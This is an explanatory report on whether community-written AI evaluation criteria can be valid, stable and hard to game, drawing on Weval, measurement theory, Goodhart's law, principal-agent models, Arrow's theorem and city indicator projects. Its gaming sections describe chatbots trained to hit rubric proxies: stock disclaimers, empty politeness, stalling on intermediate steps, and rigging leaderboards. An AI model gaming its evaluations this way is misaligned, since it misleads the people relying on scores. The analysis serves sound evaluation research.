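# Can community-written evaluation criteria for AI be valid, stable and hard to game?

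## What community-written criteria are, and what valid, stable and hard to game mean

Community-written evaluation criteria are statements of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should or should not do, and the people affected by the system decide what to include. Most tests of AI systems come from the companies that build them or from academic researchers, but some organisations now let clinicians, teachers, civic groups and other members of the public write their own. They hope that developers will use the results to improve their products and that governments will use them to choose between products. For that to work, the scores have to be valid, meaning they measure what the community cares about; stable, meaning they come out much the same when someone repeats the exercise; and hard to game, meaning they keep their meaning once developers try to score well.

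A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. A *criterion* is one statement of what a good result must do or avoid. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a rater uses to score an answer. The rater is increasingly a *model judge*, an AI model that applies the rubric to another model's answers in place of a human. An *indicator*, a term from city planning and social statistics, is a statistic used to track a condition nobody can measure directly. For example, the size of a salmon run can be an indicator of a watershed's health.

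### Weval and the case for community authorship

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on bringing public input into AI, runs an open platform called Weval where people can write such tests. According to Weval's documentation, an author writes a file called a blueprint, which lists prompts (the questions or conversations that go to the models) and, under each prompt, the criteria the answer should meet. Ordinary software checks the exact criteria, such as whether the answer contains a certain phrase or runs to between 50 and 100 words. Other criteria are in plain language, such as the documentation's example "be empathetic and understanding." Model judges, two by default, rate how far the answer meets each of these at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The platform runs the same blueprint against many models, averages the judges' ratings and publishes the results. Weval also repeats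 evaluations automatically, so that a change in a model's behaviour after a new release shows up in its scores.

The main argument for letting communities write evaluation criteria is that they know things AI companies don't. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* asks the reader to imagine a doctor in Mumbai whose patient has joint pain, fatigue and slight hair loss. The chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections from poor sanitation, although the patient eats well and lives in good conditions. It overlooks the autoimmune diseases that are common in women of her age. A teacher in rural Montana asks for a biology lesson plan and gets field trips to museums hours away. Both can see what went wrong, but neither has a way to get that knowledge into the model's development. A company in San Francisco can't test for every clinic and classroom, so the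 project proposes giving the doctor and the teacher tools to run their own tests.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* likewise argues that tests of how a model performs in a particular setting lag behind tests of risk and misuse and of raw capabilities such as reasoning and coding, which are advancing quickly. Civic activists in Taiwan want to know whether a model can summarise policy proposals without partisan bias, and support networks for victims of domestic violence in Mexico want to know whether one can sustain trauma-informed counselling in Spanish. General benchmarks don't measure either ability, and much of the knowledge needed to do so is tacit and held by people who have watched these systems succeed and fail.

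The doctor and the teacher are illustrations, but practitioners have found real failures of the same kind. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Models Know What Women, Peace and Security Is* (2026), two specialists describe models that wrote a military briefing about 8,000 displaced people without mentioning women or girls. So there is a strong case that outsiders notice things developers miss. But specifying disrespect takes a different skill from recognising it, so outsiders may not be able to write down what they notice in a form that a machine can score.

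### From a vague word to a score

Social scientists have worked on that problem for decades, because they too measure things, such as democracy, that nobody can observe directly and that people disagree about. *Measurement Validity*, by the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), describes measurement as a chain with four levels. *Position*, by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), adapts the chain to generative AI. In an invented example of the chain, a clinic gives its patients a health chatbot, and the patients ask that it "speak respectfully".

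| Level | What it is | The clinic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Vague concept | Everything people mean by the word | Respect: courtesy, patience, privacy, being taken seriously |
| Precise definition | The meaning people settle on, tied to things a reader of the answer can observe | Formal address for older patients; no blame for coming late; a direct reply to the question |
| Instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | 40 prompts, three weighted criteria, two model judges |
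| Score | The result for each case | 0.65 for one answer |

(Adcock and Collier call the instrument an "indicator", which is not the civic sense of the word given above.)

Moving from the vague concept to the definition takes an argument about meaning, which anyone who knows the clinic can join, while moving from the definition to the instrument takes technical work. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to skip the definition and go straight to the instrument, which leaves the choices about meaning in code and annotation guidelines that outsiders can hardly access. If researchers wrote the definition out as a separate step, people with no technical training could dispute it. Wallach and colleagues' running example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher might list the linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, and disabled people might reply that the list omits a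 pattern they know well, calling them "inspirational".

Defining what a criterion means is the natural step for a community to take part in, but a platform like Weval makes that step easy to miss. If a clinic types only "speaks respectfully" under a prompt, it hasn't defined respect. The model judge then applies whatever notion of respect it learned in training, which nobody has agreed to or even seen. Dhole and Clarke (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, note that rubrics in ordinary language are often ambiguous for this sort of reason. The danger is probably greatest where the meaning depends on culture. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) reports that model judges diverged systematically from human experts on implicit cultural criteria.

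Communities have a stake in the arithmetic as well. On Weval the score for an answer with a plain list of criteria is a weighted average,

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where each s is the rating on one criterion and each w is its weight. Suppose the patients care most about blame and give it a weight of 3, against 1 for each of the other two criteria. An answer that earns 1 for its form of address, 0.5 on blame and 0.75 for directness scores (1 + 1.5 + 0.75) / 5 = 0.65. With equal weights the same answer scores 0.75. The weights look like a technical setting, but they record what the patients think matters.

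Even the choice to average scores is a judgement about values. With equal weights, an answer that scolds a patient for coming late but does everything else perfectly still gets 0.67, and the patients may feel that it deserves zero. Dhole and Clarke point out that weighted sums are bad at letting one criterion override the rest, and they propose writing rubrics as short computer programs that can do this. However, fewer members of a patient group can read a rubric written this way. Simple formatting mistakes can also change a score. Weval's documentation includes a warning about one that turns joint requirements into alternatives, and an example in which low-scoring alternatives lower a 75% average to 42.5%.

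### Writing criteria, and other ways of taking part

People can take part in an evaluation without deciding what it measures. They can supply the questions, rate the answers, or give their views to someone else who writes the criteria. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that participants usually come in only at the end, to rate a model's output.

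Published evaluations often mix these roles. Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* features a test on civic and health questions in Sri Lanka. Factum, a local partner organisation, supplied the prompts, but Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, assembled the rubrics that define a good answer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes Samiksha, a much larger Indian project. Its organisers interviewed civil society groups, had data workers write queries informed by those interviews, and collected more than 100,000 human evaluations of the answers. Being consulted, writing questions or rating answers does not by itself give participants control of the criteria.

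The clinic's criteria are community-written only if the patients could have replaced "formal address" with something else. Patients might also help by sending in forty questions, marking a hundred answers, or commenting on a draft the clinic's managers wrote, but these contributions alone wouldn't make the criteria community-written.

"The patients" is a loose term. A doctor who writes criteria for a medical chatbot knows a great deal, but the patient has different interests and will notice different things. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) considers several candidates for the public whose feedback should shape AI evaluation: people who use the product, people who answer polls or join studies, and anyone who chooses to report a problem. Records of use show what people did with a system but little about why they did it or what came of it. Researchers can ask study participants about that,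 but they only reach people willing to work for the pay on offer, typically up to $10 an hour. Similarly, patients who felt insulted may have stopped coming to the clinic, so they won't be at the meeting where the others write the rubric.

### Validity

*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. It can fail at any step of the measurement. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes every measurement task as measuring an amount of a concept in instances from a population, and treats validity problems as mismatches between levels of the measurement process. The clinic wants to know how much respect the chatbot's answers show its own patients. If all forty prompts are in English and half the patients write in another language, the score describes the wrong population, however good the criteria are.

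Adcock and Collier define validity narrowly, as whether scores reflect the precise definition of a concept. They treat disputes about the vague concept behind that definition as important but separate. By their standard, a clinic could have a perfectly valid measure of a definition that its patients reject. That standard is too narrow for community-written criteria, whose appeal is that they capture what the community means. The definition has to match what the patients mean, and the scores have to match the definition. Wallach and colleagues apply their checks to both requirements.

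Some of those checks are easy to apply in the clinic. Patients can say whether the definition leaves out something important. Staff can check whether the model judges' ratings agree, as they should, with patients' own ratings of the same answers. They can also compare the scores with the length of the answers or the number of times "please" appears. If the scores track either too closely, the rubric is measuring verbosity or surface politeness.

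A criterion can be popular, meaning that many people endorse it, or legitimate, meaning that the right people chose it by a fair procedure, without being valid. Every patient might vote for "speak respectfully" in a well-run meeting, and the judges might still reward only honorifics. The case for community authorship sometimes rests more on legitimacy than on knowledge. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* argues that no group of experts could define political bias in a way that all sides in the United States would accept, and reports over 70% consensus across political groups after about 1,000 people deliberated. That is evidence that people agree on a definition, but it leaves open whether scores based on the definition track bias. Legitimacy and validity do overlap somewhat, because Wallach and colleagues' checks on validity include the consequences of a measurement,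 including its effect on a group that had no part in defining the concept. The distinction is still useful because neither property guarantees the other.

### Stability

"Stable" covers two properties. *Repeatability* is how closely the result from a second panel, rater, judge or run matches the first. *Drift* is change over time in what a set of criteria contains or measures, whether or not anyone intended it.

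Suppose the clinic's chatbot scores 0.65 on Monday and 0.71 on Tuesday. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* notes that generative models can produce different outputs for the same input, so the chatbot may have worded its answers differently. Or the judges may have rated identical answers differently. To find out, staff can save Monday's answers and have the same judges score them again. Replacing the judges with other models tests whether the scores depend on the choice of judges, and asking a second group of patients to write a rubric from scratch tests whether the criteria depend on who writes them. A rubric can produce consistent scores when the same judges rescore the same answers, even if a second group of patients would write a very different rubric.

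A repeatable score can still be invalid, for example when a judge mistakes bluntness for rudeness every time. Adcock and Collier report that methodologists disagree about whether a valid score must also be repeatable. Some regard noisy scores as valid if they are right on average, while others hold that no score with a lot of random error can be valid. The stricter view is safer for a clinic choosing between two chatbots based on a single run.

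Drift can be deliberate. If the patients decide in the second year to add a criterion about discussing an illness in front of relatives, and they date and explain the change, that is a *revision*. The new scores can't be compared with last year's until staff score the old answers against the new rubric. Other drift happens without a decision by the community. The platform might replace its default judges, so that the same criteria yield different ratings. Or younger patients might come to hear formal address as cold, so that the rubric no longer matches what they mean by respect even though its wording hasn't changed.

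The chatbot's behaviour will also change when its developer updates it. The clinic set out to detect this change, which is separate from drift in the criteria, and can do so only if the criteria and the judges stay stable in the meantime.

### Gaming

*Gaming* means raising a score without improving what it stands for, or even while making it worse. In a discussion of how researchers evaluate information-retrieval systems, Thomas (2026) separates a system's actual effectiveness from its apparent effectiveness, which is the score it receives. The score is a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for actual effectiveness, and a more valid evaluation is a better proxy. Gaming raises apparent effectiveness without the rise in actual effectiveness that real improvement brings.

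The clinic's developer could raise the chatbot's score by having it open every reply with "Thank you for your trust, madam." It could also train the chatbot to stop mentioning missed doses, since talking about them can lead to blame. The score would then go up while the care got worse. If the chatbot learned to mention missed doses without scolding, the score would go up because patients were getting what they had asked for. Training that rewards whatever the judges reward can produce the first two outcomes without anyone cheating. This is one reason people cite Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

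The published score doesn't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, the clinic needs evidence that the developer couldn't optimize for, such as patients' ratings of new conversations, or *held-back items*, which are test questions or criteria kept secret from those who are scored. Anyone, including developers, can inspect and reuse the blueprints in Weval's public library, so those blueprints can't serve as held-back items. This openness helps critics check a rubric, but it also helps companies train on it.

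### Why cities are a useful comparison

In civic indicator projects such as Sustainable Seattle, residents of many cities have chosen the statistics by which to judge the place where they live. They had to turn a word like "sustainable" into something countable and settle whose view of it prevailed. Some of these projects are old enough to show how those choices turned out years later, which AI evaluations are not. The comparison is weakest on gaming. Officials can manipulate a statistic or neglect whatever it leaves out, but they cannot try thousands of variations on a city overnight and keep the ones that raise its scores. An AI developer can do roughly that with a rubric and a model judge, and some groups that write public criteria want developers to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project, for example, plans benchmarks for truthfulness and impartiality that laboratories can optimise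 for directly during training.

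## What theory predicts: proxies, incentives and combined preferences

Once a developer works to raise a community's score, the score may no longer reflect what the community cares about. Economists and computer scientists have worked out mathematically when this happens and how bad it can get, but only under certain assumptions, some of which fit an AI company better than others. A separate body of theory covers how to produce one leaderboard when several communities rank the same chatbots differently.

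### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law began as a remark about the money supply by Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't set it directly, so they targeted a measure of the quantity of money. Each country tended to pick the measure whose link to national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of those links had broken. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account evidently written by Goodhart and reposted on a central banking blog, the breakdowns were worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He based this on limited observation and meant it half as a joke, and in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*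 he calls it "a throwaway line in a speech".

According to the reposted account, authorities who set a target may ignore manipulation they notice, because they want to show that they met the target. People who cite the law usually leave this out. An organisation that runs a community benchmark would also be tempted to ignore manipulation if its funders judged it by how much the scores rose.

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about how to evaluate government social programmes. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to track. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. A department could raise it by not recording complaints until it had solved them. Some police forces also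 offered a burglar a lighter sentence if he confessed to a string of unsolved burglaries, possibly including ones he hadn't committed. These practices made the statistic wrong and the justice system work worse. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

If a clinic publishes a rubric for respectful speech and only Goodhart's law applies, patients can no longer use the scores to tell which chatbot is respectful. If Campbell's law applies too, the rubric may also make the chatbots worse. Neither Goodhart nor Campbell estimated how much pressure on a measure it takes to cause these effects.

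### Four ways for a criterion to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort such failures into four types by mechanism. They note that these types don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. The criteria in the table are invented.

| Variant | What goes wrong | A community-written criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors | "Explains an eviction notice clearly": the best of 30 chatbots also got generous marks |
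| Extremal | A link that holds in the normal range fails at the extreme | "Uses examples from local life": one helps, fifteen bury the answer |
| Causal | Someone raises the score without touching what used to produce it | "Gives the local clinic's number": adding the number doesn't teach the chatbot about the area |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the criterion | "Admits uncertainty": the developer adds a stock disclaimer to every answer |

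No choice of measure avoids the regressional kind, but it is the mildest. In the simplest version, a score is true quality plus random error. If quality and error vary by the same amount, a chatbot that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. The top scorer is still the best choice, and nobody has cheated. Keeping the rubric secret doesn't help, because luck affects the scores whether or not the developer has read it. It does help against the stock disclaimer, which depends on the developer knowing or guessing what the judges reward.

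The damage from hard optimization depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the difference depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. A model judge that is usually a little off may therefore be a safer target than one that is nearly always right but gives full marks to some rare, terrible kind of answer, because a developer who searches hard for high scores will tend to find that kind. To learn about the tail, a community has to check answers from a model trained against the rubric, since ordinary answers reveal little about it.

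Communities can also write criteria that reward a means as though it were the end. For example, patients who want a correct diagnosis might ask that the chatbot "asks about symptoms first". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a simple constructed case, that even a small reward for a means can be disastrous. An agent can stay at an intermediate step or go on to the real goal, which brings a large one-off reward M followed by a long period with little reward. If the designer mistakenly gives the agent M/20 for every moment at the intermediate step, its best strategy is to stay there forever. The equivalent is a chatbot that keeps asking about symptoms and never gives an opinion. The result depends on the agent being able to collect the small reward repeatedly, so a rubric that rates a whole conversation once, with a maximum of 1 on each criterion, removes most of that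 incentive.

### Rewarding only the work that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Earlier economic theory had mostly treated a job as one task, so it couldn't account for the shift in effort that opponents feared.

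In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model an employer wants a worker to do several things. The worker decides how much effort to put into each, and the employer sees only noisy measures of some of them. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a commission on measured results. With two tasks, of which only the first is measurable, the best commission depends on

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. The Cs describe how the worker's costs change with effort, and the fraction is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The full formula also shrinks the commission when measurement is noisy, because the worker then bears more risk. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 4 and an hour on thinking skills is worth 6. If each extra hour on basics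 takes half an hour from thinking skills, the result is 4 − 3 = 1, and a small commission makes sense. If it takes a full hour, the result is 4 − 6 = −2, and the employer shouldn't reward test scores at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no effort on these is worth nothing. They prove that the best contract in this case is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would move all of the builder's effort to punctuality. The proof assumes the builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks.

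A community could copy the flat fee by publishing its scores without tying them to purchasing decisions. But that wouldn't put the developer in the builder's position. AI companies already compete hard on sales and general benchmarks, and the developer will keep pursuing those if the patients' scores don't affect purchases. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for competing tasks. A patient group can't cut the rewards for good coding scores. Rewarding performance on its own rubric may be its only option, and the multitask model then supports doing so, provided that the rubric measures something the market was ignoring.

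The prediction of neglect also assumes that the tasks compete for effort. If they reinforce each other, the fraction in the formula becomes negative and the best commission rises. Training a chatbot to answer questions directly might also make it clearer and more accurate, or it might make it curt. We can't tell which from theory, because it depends on how these systems learn.

### What happens to the things a rubric leaves out

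*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose instructions mention only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. All of these attributes draw on limited resources. The paper proves that if the machine's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute its instructions mention.

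Their example is a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. This happens whichever two attributes they reward. Because of the early rise, a developer who uses an incomplete rubric lightly could still do some good.

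A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Privacy might be an example for the clinic, since a chatbot that leaks medical records does far more harm than a merely careless one. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large loss where other rules or laws keep the omitted attributes from falling far.

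A smaller, invented example puts numbers on the problem. Suppose four attributes of a medical chatbot matter equally: accuracy, clarity, respect and privacy. The developer has 100 units of effort to divide among them, and total value is the sum of the square roots of the effort on each,

value = √e₁ + √e₂ + √e₃ + √e₄.

Because of the square roots, the first units of effort on an attribute help more than later ones, so an even split gives the highest possible total. It puts 25 on each attribute, and since √25 = 5, the total is 20. Then a community publishes a rubric, and the developer moves all the effort to the attributes in it.

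| Attributes in the rubric | Effort on each | Value of the measured part | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | rises from 5 to 10 | falls from 20 to 10 |
| 2 | 50 | rises from 10 to 14.1 | falls from 20 to 14.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | rises from 15 to 17.3 | falls from 20 to 17.3 |
| 4 | 25 | stays at 20 | stays at 20 |

When the rubric covers only one of the four attributes, the score doubles but the chatbot's value halves. Anyone who saw only the published scores would think the rubric had been a great success. Even when the rubric covers three attributes, the score rises by 2.3 while the total value falls by 2.7.

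The result of this calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the rubric. The total is 14.1 whether the company writes a rubric about accuracy and clarity or patients write one about respect and privacy. Combining the two rubrics raises it to 20. Community authorship helps here only if it adds criteria missing from earlier rubrics.

Coverage, though, means the share of what people value that a rubric includes, not the number of criteria. Suppose respect counts three times as much as each of the other attributes, so that its term in the sum becomes 3√e. The best possible total is then 34.6. A rubric with only respect gets 30, while a rubric with the other three attributes gets 17.3. Patients may well know better than the company which attribute matters most, so a short rubric from them could beat a longer one from the company.

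The example's result also depends on several other assumptions. One is that the developer starts from the even split, so an incomplete rubric can only make things worse. Communities usually write criteria because they think the developer is far from that split. If the developer had started with 97 units in accuracy and 1 in each of the other attributes, the total would have been about 12.8. Any two-attribute rubric would then raise it to 14.1, and any three-attribute rubric to 17.3.

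Total effort is also fixed here, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model a reward can increase it. To get back to a total of 20 with three attributes in the rubric, the developer would need to put in 133 units of effort instead of 100. With only one attribute, it would need 400. So extra effort could plausibly make up for a small gap in coverage but probably not for a large one.

Finally, the developer knows exactly what is in the rubric. Suppose instead that the community scores only one of the four attributes, drawn at random after the developer has finished. The developer's best plan is then the even split, and the total stays at 20 even though the test covers only one attribute. This is the best theoretical argument for held-back criteria. It works only if all four attributes are in the draw and the developer expects them to be, so holding criteria back won't protect privacy if nobody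 in the community thought to include it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything its instructions don't mention, which they concede is hard when the list of such things is long and partly unknown. The other is to keep revising the instructions. At each step people reward the attributes that currently matter most to them, let the machine work briefly, and then choose again. They prove that each step makes people better off if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A clinic could revise its rubric every few months, but a developer can train and test many versions of a chatbot in that time. Frequent revisions would also make scores harder to compare over time, so any gain in validity would come with some loss of stability.

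### Combining several communities' rankings

So far we have considered a single community that agrees on what matters. Now suppose a school district wants a tutoring chatbot, and teachers, parents and pupils each test the same three chatbots with their own criteria.

- Teachers rank them A, B, C.
- Parents rank them B, C, A.
- Pupils rank them C, A, B.

Suppose two out of three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Because these majority preferences form a cycle, any leaderboard will contradict the majority on at least one pair. If the district holds knockout votes, the result depends on which pair goes first. Starting with A and B makes C the winner, because A beats B and then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins that vote but loses the next one to A. The official who sets the order can therefore choose the winner even if every group's preferences stay the same.

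The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no cleverer voting rule fully escapes such trouble. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for AI benchmarks, with tasks in the role of voters and AI models in the role of candidates. With communities as the voters, the conditions are these:

- *Non-dictatorship*: no single community's ranking always decides the result.
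- *Pareto efficiency*: if every community puts A above B, the leaderboard does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of A and B on the leaderboard depends only on how the communities order those two, and not on what other chatbots are in the test.
- *Universality*: the rule works for any combination of rankings of three or more chatbots.

No rule that turns separate rankings into one overall ranking can meet all four. The one existing benchmarks usually break is independence. Many of them rank models by *win rate*, the share of task-by-task comparisons with other models that each one wins. In an example from Zhang and Hardt with three models and nine tasks, the first and second models tie with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. Adding a fourth model doesn't change the order of the original three on any task, but the second model beats it on all nine tasks, while the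 first beats it on only six. The second model now leads with 19 wins out of 27, compared with 16 for the first. A developer could in principle exploit this by entering an extra model for its favourite to beat.

Arrow's theorem applies just as much to three panels of professors, so it isn't an argument against letting communities write criteria. The problem it describes can also be avoided in several ways. The district doesn't need a single ranking if it can buy different chatbots for different groups or publish three leaderboards. And if the disagreement runs along one line, such as from strict tutors to lenient ones, and each group prefers whichever tutor is closest to its ideal, majority preferences don't form a cycle. Only data can show whether real communities disagree in this way.

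Another way to avoid the problem is to average scores instead of combining rankings, as Weval does. Scores show how strongly a group feels, but averaging them assumes that a point means the same to everyone. Suppose teachers and parents both give A 0.55 and B 0.50, while pupils give A 0.20 and B 0.90. B wins by 0.63 to 0.43, although two of the three groups prefer A. That result may be right if A is nearly useless to pupils, but the averages would be the same if pupils just used more of the scale.

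### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem shows that trouble is possible but not how common or serious it is. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure that on existing benchmarks, none of them written by communities. In their title they call the trade-off they found "inherent", but it is an empirical pattern, and they prove only the benchmark version of Arrow's theorem.

They define *diversity* as how much tasks disagree about the ranking of the models. It is 0 when every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 when the rankings look random. *Sensitivity*, the opposite of stability, is the largest change in the final ranking that they could cause with alterations that shouldn't matter. For benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top 20% of models and looked for the set of weaker models that would reorder them most when added. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the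 correct answers in each task with random ones, which pulls every model's score on the task towards chance without changing which model is ahead.

Scrambling a task's answers has the same effect on the ranking as giving the task less weight. So for averaged benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt were in effect asking how far someone could change the ranking by changing the weights. Every community has to choose weights when it writes a rubric.

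They tested seven benchmarks that use averages and eleven that use win rates. Diversity and sensitivity rose together in both groups. For averaged benchmarks, the correlation was 0.96 when they measured sensitivity by the share of model pairs that swapped order, and 0.77 when they used the largest move by a single model. For win-rate benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and at worst 12% of pairs swapped. OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of pairs could swap. Even when they left at least half of every OpenLLM task intact, so that no task counted more than twice as much as another, some model could move by about 45 places out of 100.

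Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive change, so these are worst cases, and an ordinary disagreement about weights would presumably have a smaller effect. The sample is small, and the trend lines also include two artificial benchmarks at the extremes, one with random scores and one that repeats a single task 100 times. The pattern still makes sense, because the more the tasks differ in how they rank models, the more the winner depends on the weights.

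This is a problem for community-written criteria, because much of their value comes from disagreeing with existing tests. If a benchmark adds criteria from Sri Lankan civic groups and Mexican support networks, they will add little to the ranking if they rank the models just as the old tests did, but if they rank them differently, the combined leaderboard will depend heavily on how much weight each group gets. A community can avoid this problem by publishing its own ranking separately. Zhang and Hardt's measure also doesn't capture repeatability, such as whether a second panel would write similar criteria.

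The rule for combining results also affects how easy a leaderboard is to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat training on a benchmark's tasks as bribing voters, and calculate how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the leaderboard averaged scores and 22 when it used win rates. On another, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the medians were 16 and 44.5. They also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under win rates. This means no known method is fast in every case, but a developer may still find a good set for a particular leaderboard.

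Win rates were therefore the hardest to rig by training, even though they can be manipulated by adding entrants. A community group that expects developers to train on its public criteria might reasonably use win rates anyway and control who can enter. The calculations assume that the developer can see every task and that training on one task doesn't change the model's results on the others. The developer would need fewer tasks if training on one community's criteria also raised scores on similar criteria from another, and could need more if it lowered them, as in the example with the fixed effort budget.

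## Case histories: how cities chose their indicators

The models in the previous section predict that the things a rubric leaves out tend to get worse. If they are right, how a community chooses what to include matters a lot. Volunteers in Jacksonville, Florida, began choosing indicators for their city in 1985, and several groups in and around Seattle have done the same since. The projects differ in who could propose an indicator and, more importantly, in who could remove one.

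### Jacksonville

In the mid-1980s, executives considering bringing a business to Jacksonville kept asking the Chamber of Commerce for numbers on the city's schools, race relations and environment. The Chamber didn't have them. *Measuring Progress* (Swain, 2002) describes how this led the Chamber to work with Jacksonville Community Council Inc. (JCCI), a nonprofit through which citizens study local problems. JCCI, where Swain was associate director, wanted a way to tell whether conditions in the city were improving. It ran the project, and the Chamber took part and contributed money.

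*Towards a Sustainable Community* (Kim, 2000), a master's paper in urban planning, describes how the indicators were chosen. Nine of the ten steering committee members each chaired a subcommittee on one area of life, such as education, health or mobility. Any citizen could join, and more than 100 people took part. Each subcommittee met four times over the summer of 1985. JCCI's staff brought them responses to a questionnaire in the local newspaper and suggestions people had sent in after television announcements. The subcommittees settled on 75 indicators.

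The volunteers also drew up criteria for a good indicator, including one they called validity. To meet it, an indicator had to bear directly on the quality of life, and a diverse group of people had to agree on whether a rise in it was good or bad. This mostly tests whether people interpret the number the same way, which is useful because a statistic can't show progress to everyone if only half the city sees it as good news. But people can agree that less crime is better even if the police record only some crimes. JCCI partly addressed this problem with a separate criterion, which required the source to compile its figures fairly and by the same method each year.

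Requiring agreement also gives a minority some power to keep indicators off the list. If landlords and tenants disagreed about whether rising rents are good for the city, rents would be left out, however much they matter to tenants. Another criterion ruled out anything the community couldn't improve through public decisions. Jacksonville therefore doesn't track spiritual wellbeing, although some other projects do and some residents may well consider it part of a good life.

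JCCI relied on data that others already collected. Swain admits that this limited the project to things the community had already seen a need to count. The main exception was an annual telephone poll, which a local polling firm donated. The poll let JCCI report the crime rate next to the share of people who felt safe walking alone at night in their neighbourhood, as well as how many people thought racism was a problem in the city. So the Chamber's money doesn't seem to have kept awkward subjects off the list. But this is a weak test of the sponsor's influence, because the executives the Chamber was courting had been asking about race relations.

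At first the indicators covered Duval County as a whole, on the assumption that life was much the same throughout it. Swain concedes that this assumption was wrong. A county average can be accurate even when few people live in a neighbourhood that resembles it.

### Sustainable Seattle

Sustainable Seattle grew out of a one-day forum in November 1990. Kim puts the attendance at over 70, while Anderson, in *Indicators of Sustainability*, puts it at over 150. The volunteers who continued the work defined sustainability as "long-term cultural, economic, and environmental health and vitality". According to Meadows (1993), an environmental scientist who wrote about the project at the time, they listed the adjectives alphabetically because they couldn't decide which mattered most. In a later article, Meadows says they had argued about the word "sustainable" for six months.

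Listing the indicators alphabetically was a way to avoid weighting them. A city project can do that because it can publish each trend separately and let readers decide which ones matter.

Next, a task team that included an economist, an engineer and a social worker drafted 29 key indicators, plus some secondary ones and some that were hard to measure but provocative. The team then organised a civic panel of about 150 people, who worked through the draft in four workshops during 1992:

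1. Panel members imagined the city a generation later. Afterwards they read the draft on their own and sent in written comments.
2. They split into ten topic groups, and each group worked on a list of about ten indicators.
3. They refined the lists, using criteria from the task team.
4. They discussed how the indicators were connected and how people in the city might use them.

The plan was to cut each topic to five indicators, for a total of 50, but Meadows reports that the panel couldn't do it and stopped at 99. By then some 200 people had given over 2,500 hours to the project, about 12 hours each.

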